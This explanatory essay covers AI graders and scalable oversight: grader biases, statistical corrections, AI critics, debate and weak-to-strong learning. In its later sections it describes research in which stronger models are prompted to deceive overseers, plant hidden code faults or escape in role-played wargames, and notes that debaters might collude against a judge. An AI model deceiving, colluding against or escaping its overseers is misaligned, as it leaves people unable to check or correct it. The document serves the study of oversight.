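Anthropic still uses a constitution, but a very different one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and lists several of those models as authors. It covers the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

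Anthropic's older post, *Claude's Constitution*, described two uses of the principles in training, the first of which was critique and revision. Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, states that the constitution is used at various stages of training and that Claude itself uses it to make training data, including "rankings of possible responses". A ranking is a set of labels, so this confirms that a Claude model acts as a grader for Claude's training. The announcement does not specify how many rankings there are, how much weight they have relative to human labels, or how often a person checks them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues published their principles, their prompts and the number of AI and human labels, so outsiders can learn more about that experiment than about the grading behind current models.

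Lyu and Rahmani discuss three of the methods OpenAI has published for putting written rules into training: Rule-Based Rewards, safe-completion training and deliberative alignment. In each, a prompted language model decides whether an answer satisfies a rule. The rules may be public, but it is hard to inspect how the model applies them to a particular answer. Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, write that cheap, weak graders remain a common practical choice for training on rubrics, but they don't name the developers that use them.

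### Are AI graders cheaper, faster and more consistent?

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues used 2023 list prices to estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Their AI figure seems to leave out the second reading of the prompt that their two-step method requires. Including it would raise the cost to about $0.11, still a sixth of the human price, which was for ordinary annotators, not experts.

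Better graders cost more. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini, but Mahmoud and colleagues found it substantially more expensive to run. Written explanations add to the cost, since the grader writes one for every criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate a grader's mistakes, but acknowledges that rubric rewards depend strongly on the grader's quality. Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

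AI graders are also faster, which helps most when a developer wants to change the standard. To correct the human labels that had taught its earlier models to be evasive, Anthropic would have had to write new instructions and pay people to compare the answers again. With an AI grader, the developer can rewrite a principle and relabel the whole dataset. But Bai and colleagues themselves warn that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have hardly observed.

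AI graders are only partly consistent. They don't get tired, and Lyu and Rahmani cite a study in which two graders in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when researchers repeated the test, with a reliability above 0.95. But both were severely biased towards answers in one position. A grader that always prefers the first answer gives the same verdict each time, so a developer who tests it only by running the same prompt twice won't notice the bias.

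Explicit rules have an advantage over human comparisons because anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, while nobody can work out what standard 135,296 comparisons add up to by reading them. The principle that asks what a wise and polite person would say still leaves most of the standard to the grader, which has to supply its own idea of wisdom from its training, whereas a criterion such as "the bear returns home" leaves it much less to decide.

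## How can anyone tell whether an AI grader is right?

A developer usually checks an AI grader by having people label some of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. Agreement shows only that the grader's verdicts are typical of people's, which can be wrong. This is true even when the grader matches people as often as they match one another, and so may seem good enough to replace them.

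### GPT-4 and the 85% figure

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularized this comparison in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then chose between pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

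An AI grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always picking the answer most people prefer. If 90% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two random people will agree 82% of the time, but the grader will agree with a random person 90% of the time. This also happens when the majority is wrong. If 80% of people accept each claim in a set of fluent but false claims, two random people will agree 68% of the time, while a grader that accepts every claim will agree with a random person 80% of the time despite being wrong about every claim.

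Agreement also depends on which pairs of answers the developer chooses for the test. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. In training, the grader often has to compare several answers from the same policy to the same prompt. These are likely to be close in quality, so a test on easy pairs will overstate how well the grader does in training.

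Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had disagreed with its judgments. These people found the reasoning sound in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes, but a plausible argument can also lead someone to abandon a right answer. A developer who wants an independent check should collect the human labels before showing anyone the grader's reasoning.

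### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether AI graders favor answers for their position or length rather than their quality. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed a grader the two answers in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original list. They then checked whether graders preferred the padded answers.

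| Grader | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The position test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders, but they declared a winner only if the same answer won twice. They also found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some for problems it could solve by itself. When it first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution for reference, it failed in only three.

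These models are now obsolete, but both biases persist. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 graders built on models whose weights anyone can download. It used LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The median grader agreed with the human labels on 89% of the easy pairs. On the adversarial pairs, average agreement was 45.6%, worse than chance, even after the researchers averaged the results from both answer orders. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%.

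Averaging over the two answer orders lowered the score on the adversarial pairs below its original 48.3%, because the position bias had partly hidden the length bias. On an easier benchmark, it raised the score from 69.0% to 81.5%. Showing answers in both orders is worth doing, but it doesn't help when a grader favors long answers in either position.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier on the graders' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output. The classifier predicted the human labels for the adversarial pairs 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. The models therefore seem to contain useful information that their verdicts don't reflect. Extracting this information requires human labels to train the classifier and access to the model's internals.

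### Testing graders against experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested five models as graders against expert scores on four kinds of work: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, and 596 responses to harmful requests. It measured the average gap between a grader's score and the human reference score, as a share of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in one prompt.

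| Work | GPT-4.1's average error | Nonexperts' average error |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | – |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | – |

On the DNA task, which experts scored from 0 to 6, the error is about a quarter of a point. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's advantage over nonexperts at 3 points on essays and 1.5 on biology, but only the essay advantage was statistically significant. Each task had only three nonexpert graders. The AI grader cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts, which is a good case for replacing them, but not for replacing the experts, whose scores were needed to make the comparison.

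More elaborate prompts often did worse. When an AI model rewrote the rubric for harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. A program that tuned the prompt on artificial examples raised it to 46.9%. The study covered only a few older models, none of them reasoning models, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current graders. But all three error rates came from GPT-4.1 with different prompts, so a developer who changes a validated grader's prompt should validate it again.

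Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, found an even larger effect of wording. Their AI graders scored a shopping chatbot's replies for toxicity from 1 to 5, with 5 the least toxic. They measured agreement with human raters using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa and has the same scale. Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement rose from −0.398 with a short rubric to 0.757 with the longer guideline that the human raters had used. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the scale, and flipping its scores raised its agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. The longer guideline didn't always help when the same models scored replies for bias or personalisation.

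*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents software for stress-testing graders, reports that even minor formatting changes and paraphrases could change verdicts, and that no grader was robust in every test. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study by Schwinn and colleagues in which graders of harmfulness performed close to chance on answers produced by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). As with people, using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures both each grader's accuracy and how strongly graders' errors are correlated.

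### Correcting the pass rate

A grader with known error rates can still be useful, because a developer can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The grader passes some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

pass rate = θ × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − θ) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

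If a grader passes 80% of answers, accepts 95% of correct ones and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 77%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 7,690 are correct, and the grader accepts about 7,310 of them. It also accepts about 690 of the 2,310 wrong ones, for a total of 8,000 accepted answers. The calculation corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong, so training on the grader's verdicts still rewards them.

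Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to improve on it and other standard methods in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Its weakness is that the grader's error rates must themselves be estimated. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 10,000 answers and find 154 correct and 46 wrong, and the grader accepted 146 of the correct ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The estimate that the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers then rests on only 46 answers and could easily be off by 13 percentage points. Allowing for the uncertainty in both error rates, the corrected estimate of 77% has a margin of error of about 6.3 points. The 200 human labels alone also give 77%, with a margin of 5.8 points, so in this case the developer would do slightly better to ignore the AI grader.

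The correction is more attractive when the developer can reuse error rates from a large earlier test, but those rates may no longer apply. If the grader goes from accepting 30% of wrong answers to accepting 50%, while the policy stays 77% correct, the pass rate rises to about 85%. A developer who still uses the old rates will calculate that 84% of the answers are correct and mistake the seven-point difference for an improvement in the policy.

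Such a shift can occur even if the grader treats every kind of mistake as before. For example, it might accept 10% of obvious mistakes and 60% of subtle ones. If 60% of the wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers overall. As the policy learns to avoid obvious mistakes, their share of the wrong answers might fall to 20%, and the grader will then accept 50%. Training against a grader tends to cause this change because it removes the mistakes the grader catches and leaves the ones the grader misses.

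The correction is also unreliable when a grader barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can avoid old error rates by measuring the grader's bias afresh on the answers at hand. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, which they called prediction-powered inference. People label a small random sample, the AI grader labels everything, and the estimate is

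average AI label on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the small sample

In the example, the grader accepts 80% of the large set. In the sample of 200, people accept 154 answers and the grader accepts 160, so the average difference is −6/200, or −3 points. Adding that to 80% again gives an estimate of 77%, but the margin of error is now about 4.6 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 320 of them.

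The method needs fewer human labels because people only have to estimate the grader's average error, not the whole pass rate. In this sample, the human and AI labels match on 178 answers, so most of the differences are zero and their average is fairly stable. The saving disappears if the differences vary as much as the human labels. A refinement gives the AI labels less weight when they track the human labels poorly, so a useless grader doesn't make the estimate worse. With the best weight, the 200 human labels in the example give an estimate about as precise as 370 would without the grader.

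The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and AI labels across answers. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of AI labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones. A ρ² of 0.5 doubles the value of the human labels, and a ρ² of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. More AI labels can't raise the value beyond this limit, because they don't reveal anything further about where the grader and the people differ.

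High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because some matches may be due to chance, as with kappa. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that rejects a random 10% of its answers gets the pass rate exactly right, but ρ is zero and the developer saves nothing.

### Why a weaker grader saves at most half the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much any such correction can help. They assumed that each answer gets a yes/no label, that people label a random sample, and that the developer uses an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average. They treated the grader as a black box, without modelling which prompts are difficult for it. If the grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The AI grader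 can therefore at best double the value of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and its grader also makes 100 mistakes, only half of the answers the grader rejects are really wrong. For example, if the grader misses 20 of the wrong answers, it catches the other 80, and its remaining 80 mistakes must be correct answers that it rejected, which makes 160 rejections in total. The share stays at half however many wrong answers the grader misses. If the grader makes more than 100 mistakes, fewer than half of its rejections are right.

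If a grader's rejected answers are wrong more often than its accepted ones, it follows algebraically that ρ² can't exceed the share of its rejections that are right. That share is at most one half here, so ρ² is too. Even if the grader in the example caught all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes were rejecting correct ones, ρ² would be 0.44, and each human label would be worth 1.8 labels. The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes graders that are wrong so consistently that a developer could use them by reversing their verdicts.

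Without human labels to correct it, a weaker grader can also rank models in the wrong order. On a question with two possible answers, a newer model loses a point whenever it is right and the grader is wrong. If several models correctly answer every such question the grader does, plus some it gets wrong, the most accurate of them receives the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade ten leading models on that test, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the correct one.

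A grader's agreement rate limits how biased its scores can be. In the worst case, a grader with 90% agreement can overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, and the agreement rate alone can't rule this out. Without other evidence, it is safe to rank two models only if their scores differ by more than 20 points, and leading models often differ by just a few.

In practice, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, the value of a human label more than doubled only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the value nearly doubled for some models but never fully doubled for any. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little, but the value still did not double when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

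Even with the limit set by the theorem, a single measurement takes a manageable amount of work. Estimating a true rate near 90% to within two points takes about 860 human labels, or at least 430 with a grader no better than the model. Those numbers are the same whether the model has written 10,000 answers or ten million. But the developer needs a new sample for each new model, and more labels to find rare defects.

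Grading can also be much easier than answering, for example when the grader has a trusted reference answer. If the grader makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human graders who are less accurate than the model they assess. A vendor that pays crowd workers to check a strong medical model may therefore do little to reduce the number of expert labels its client needs.

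### Bounding the grader's errors

The limit applies to unbiased estimators, and Shen and colleagues deliberately use a biased one. Their method estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed human and AI labels most probable. With few human labels, this can produce absurd error rates, so they restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the human sample. The default range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and the assumption that all values were equally likely beforehand.

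In the sample of 200, this would restrict the share of wrong answers accepted to roughly 24–39% and the share of correct answers accepted to roughly 92–96%. The ranges narrow as people label more answers. If a true rate lies outside its range, the estimate will be somewhat biased, but it will also vary less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues accept the bias because the reduced variation can lower the total error.

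The method lowered the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Getting a 30% reduction from an ordinary average of human labels would take about 43% more labels. The largest gains came when human labels were scarcest. The ranges come from the human sample, so they don't account for that sample being out of date.

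Developers can also choose more carefully which answers people label. Unell and colleagues, whose method cut the number of labels needed to measure a grader's agreement with people by about a third, first compare the grader with other AI models. They draw 20 random subsets of the answers and have people label the one in which the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole set. The resulting estimates of the grader's agreement with people were on average 18.7% more accurate than those from a random subset. But the method works only to the extent that a subset typical of how AI models disagree with each other is also typical of how they disagree with people. A mistake that all the models share doesn't affect which subset is chosen.

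## Can AI help people grade what they could not grade alone?

Someone who can't find the mistake in an answer may still recognise it when someone else points it out. A reviewer might search a long program for an hour without noticing a faulty line, but need only two minutes to confirm the fault once shown it. If most difficult answers are like this, an AI model can search for mistakes and leave the decision to a person. This works only if the model's help is easier to check than the answer itself.

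### Critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI critiques help people find faults in summaries. Their labellers read a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and listed as many faults as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some of the summaries were written by the same model, some by people doing the task honestly, and some by people who had planted a hard-to-spot fault.

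The planted faults let the researchers distinguish labellers who accepted true criticisms of bad summaries from those who accepted false criticisms of good ones. Labellers found the planted fault 45% of the time with the AI critiques and 27% without them. The people who had planted the faults judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for labellers working alone. The AI critiques therefore helped labellers find more real faults without noticeably raising the share of invalid critiques.

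AI help also lowered the grades. Labellers working alone found faults in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they found faults in 78%, and the average rating was 4.9. The model could evidently describe faults it had failed to avoid when writing. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that models sometimes recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw. A warning without an explanation is much less useful because it gives the labeller nothing specific to check.

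### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code from the pipeline that produced ChatGPT's training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 family model. Given a request and the code ChatGPT wrote in response, it quoted the lines it flagged as problems and explained why it flagged each one.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, so people had to judge critiques of code whose bugs they might not have noticed themselves. The researchers therefore had contractors insert bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code, described it, and tried to make sure that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Whether a critique had found the inserted bug was fairly objective, and contractors agreed more about this than about the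 other qualities they rated.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. The researchers think people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they lacked specialised knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

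The critic also found mistakes in data that had already passed human review. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. Whenever the critic raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critic's explanations, because the critic also chose which answers to send for review. That selection is itself useful to a developer cleaning up a dataset, because it shows where to look for mistakes.

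OpenAI was starting to build such critics into its labelling process, according to its paper *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). McAleese and colleagues hadn't tested whether the resulting labels would train a better model, because the experiment was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent errors, which a majority vote wouldn't remove.

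### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A long list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an imaginary or trivial one. OpenAI could adjust this balance when it ran CriticGPT. The software generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + k × number of quoted passages

where k sets how much the software favours long critiques. Suppose one candidate quotes two passages and has a reward model score of 1.2, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.6. With k at 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.1, so the software keeps the short critique. With k at 0.3, they are 1.8 and 2.1, and it keeps the long one.

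McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would give the best training data. A missed bug lets faulty code keep a high grade, but an invented one may lead a grader to mark down code that works. The second mistake is easier for a person to prevent, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques mostly helped in this way, often deleting comments and less often adding them. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than reviews by people working unaided.

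The critics did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running either. To find wrong solutions that were hard to tell from correct ones, the researchers had ChatGPT generate many solutions and picked suitable pairs. An early critic, which made one attempt at each solution, missed most of the bugs. This is worrying for training, where a policy also produces many answers and learns to repeat the ones its grader accepts.

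### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Critics can improve how people grade the answers they read, but someone has to choose which answers people read. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues used the AI grader's own confidence to make that choice. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each labelled by three trained fact-checkers, and treated the majority label as correct.

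The AI grader was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for every sentence. A program discarded attempts in the wrong format and took the most common verdict among the rest. The confidence score was the share of valid attempts that resulted in this verdict. If 20 of 33 valid attempts resulted in "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

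The AI grader was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences (84.7% according to the study's appendix, which is still below the AI). Replacing the AI with the crowd on every sentence would therefore have made the labels worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

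By these figures, the AI labelled about 169 of the 280 sentences sent to people correctly, and the crowd about 200. The gain of roughly 30 sentences is 1.6% of the full 1,918, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, the figure that Jain and colleagues report. Sending the other 1,638 sentences to people as well would have undone the gain, because the AI labelled about 92% of them correctly and the crowd between 82% and 87%, depending on which figure for the majority vote is correct.

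Routing by confidence only works if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident, and if people don't struggle with exactly the same sentences. The AI grader met the first condition fairly well, and the crowd's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about. But the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new data.

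Routing also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of the roughly 205 labels that were still wrong belonged to sentences that no person would have seen. Volume remains a problem too, because people would have to read 15% of the answers, which would be about 146,000 in the medical training run described earlier.

### Evidence or a verdict?

Next, the researchers tried to use the AI grader to help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than the people it was supposed to help. Nine groups of crowd workers saw different parts of the AI grader's output, and a tenth worked alone. The table gives the average accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences for three of these groups.

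| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two numbers in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict moved towards its answer whether it was right or wrong. Compared with people working alone, they were about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. Because routing had selected the sentences on which the AI did worst, the losses cancelled most of the gains, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

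Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It occurred even though the participants had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Also showing them the AI's confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. A written argument probably makes a wrong verdict more persuasive, because a reader who finds each step plausible has little reason to look for evidence that the AI missed.

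Search results and quotations let people draw their own conclusions. A program had checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so a quotation could be useful even when the AI had misinterpreted it. Selecting quotations seems to have mattered, because people who saw only the search results did little better than those working alone, at 68.7%.

Showing people the AI's verdict may almost never make sense. If people reacted the same way on easier sentences, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict would work better than showing the evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI would be more accurate than the people reading its advice, and the developer could use its verdicts directly. Both thresholds are for single ratings and might shift with majority votes.

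### Why the help stopped working

In the T2.5 round, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, and again took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 37 more sentences than the crowd had got right without help. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Much of that improvement may have come from practice. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters were new to the work, while the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before. When Jain and colleagues later ran both versions with practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. The earlier comparison between groups is better evidence that the quotations helped, because all ten groups came from the same pool and worked over the same period.

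By the final round, people working alone were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. They had presumably become better at finding evidence themselves and so gained less from the AI's quotations. The AI's verdicts were still right only 60.5% of the time, so following them would now reduce people's accuracy by more than before. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked alone.

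A developer that tests a tool on new graders and then keeps using it could therefore end up with worse labels than if it had removed the tool. To detect this, the developer would have to keep some graders working without the tool and compare both groups' labels with trusted ones. Jain and colleagues could make that comparison because trained fact-checkers could determine whether a sentence was accurate. The researchers expect such trusted labels to become harder to collect as AI improves.

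### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge answers that a person can't check directly. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. In training, the winner would receive the reward.

Suppose the bear story has grown into a long novel, and the judge has to decide, without reading it, whether the bear returns home. One debater argues that it does and quotes a passage in which the bear sets off for home. The other quotes the next chapter, in which the bear turns back. The judge now only has to compare two passages. Debate should favour the truth if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one against an opponent who has read the same book.

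Experiments with debate have given mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier work, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story, but it brought little benefit when the judge had the same information, even with more rounds. Two studies from 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with stories the judges hadn't read, in which judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This result is encouraging because debate would be of little use if better debaters were just better at winning with false answers.

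One of the ten groups in the fact-checking study saw a simple version of debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people working alone, though the difference wasn't significant. They didn't over-rely on the AI, possibly because they ignored the arguments. This version had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for a given side, so it was a weak test of debate. It still shows that two opposing arguments aren't automatically more useful than one.

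The need for unequal information also limits which training data debate could improve. Debate suits questions about a long document, where a debater can point to the decisive sentence. A judge who has a whole proof but can't follow it may learn much less from two models that disagree about one of its lines. A conversation with a single model can also help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

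### How much weaker can the overseer be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a usually stronger opponent from getting its way, and rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The probability that the overseer wins is

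1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

The scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An overseer that scores 400 points below its opponent in a game wins about 9% of the time. The researchers gave each model one score for each role in each game and compared those scores with its general score on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third judged them without access to the source text. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge, which is a favourable pattern for oversight. On the fourth set, capability made little difference in either role.

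The researchers then estimated what would happen if developers built up oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each stage more likely to succeed, but every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose general ability helps both roles equally, and the overseer's role is easier by 400 points. An overseer 400 points weaker than the target then has a 50% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, each stage has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced models between them, each stage has an 82% chance, but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

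Using the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success when the first overseer is 400 points weaker in general ability than the final system:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player with a hidden role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
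| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimate therefore gives little reason to trust a much weaker judge, even though judges with more general ability did better in the experiments.

The numbers are quite uncertain. They depend on the fitted trends continuing without levelling off. In the code game, for example, even the best attackers didn't succeed significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to extend the trend well beyond the observed results. Scores on Chatbot Arena also partly reflect what users like. In all four games, the opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, whereas a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it. The experiments also didn't allow for the possibility that two debaters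 might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Learning from a weaker grader

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the grader's judgement. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation instead studies how much a stronger model can learn from the grader's poor labels. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the question as whether a strong pretrained model fine-tuned on labels from weak supervisors can outperform those supervisors.

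Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023, using a small model in place of the human grader. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when they changed the training objective to encourage confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do.

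They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak grader) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak grader)

If the weak grader is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the grader's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, for a score of 67%. A strong model that does only as well as its grader scores zero.

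A strong model can outperform its grader because of what it learned in pretraining. It may already have a good idea of what makes a sentence false, so it can learn from a few thousand imperfect labels that the developer cares about falsehood. If the grader's errors follow no pattern, like Wu's random label flips, the correct rule still predicts the labels better than any other. But if the grader accepts every false sentence that sounds fluent, "accept fluent sentences" predicts the labels better than "accept true ones", and a strong model can learn that rule instead.

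It is hard to tell whether a real case is more like the first or the second. The formula requires correct labels, so researchers can use it only on questions that somebody can already answer. People's mistakes on harder questions may have more of a pattern than a small model's mistakes on easy ones, particularly if the graders are in a hurry.

Ye and Benton used the same measure, but their expert was stronger than the policy, so their results mostly concern cases where good judgement is scarce rather than cases where the grader cannot judge the work well. The exception is their simplest method, in which the small grader had only the expert's instructions. Even this method's partial gains depended on the expert, which checked the policy every 50 to 100 training steps so that the researchers could stop when the policy's scores began to fall, which happened within a few hundred steps.

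## What happens when a model is trained against an AI grader?

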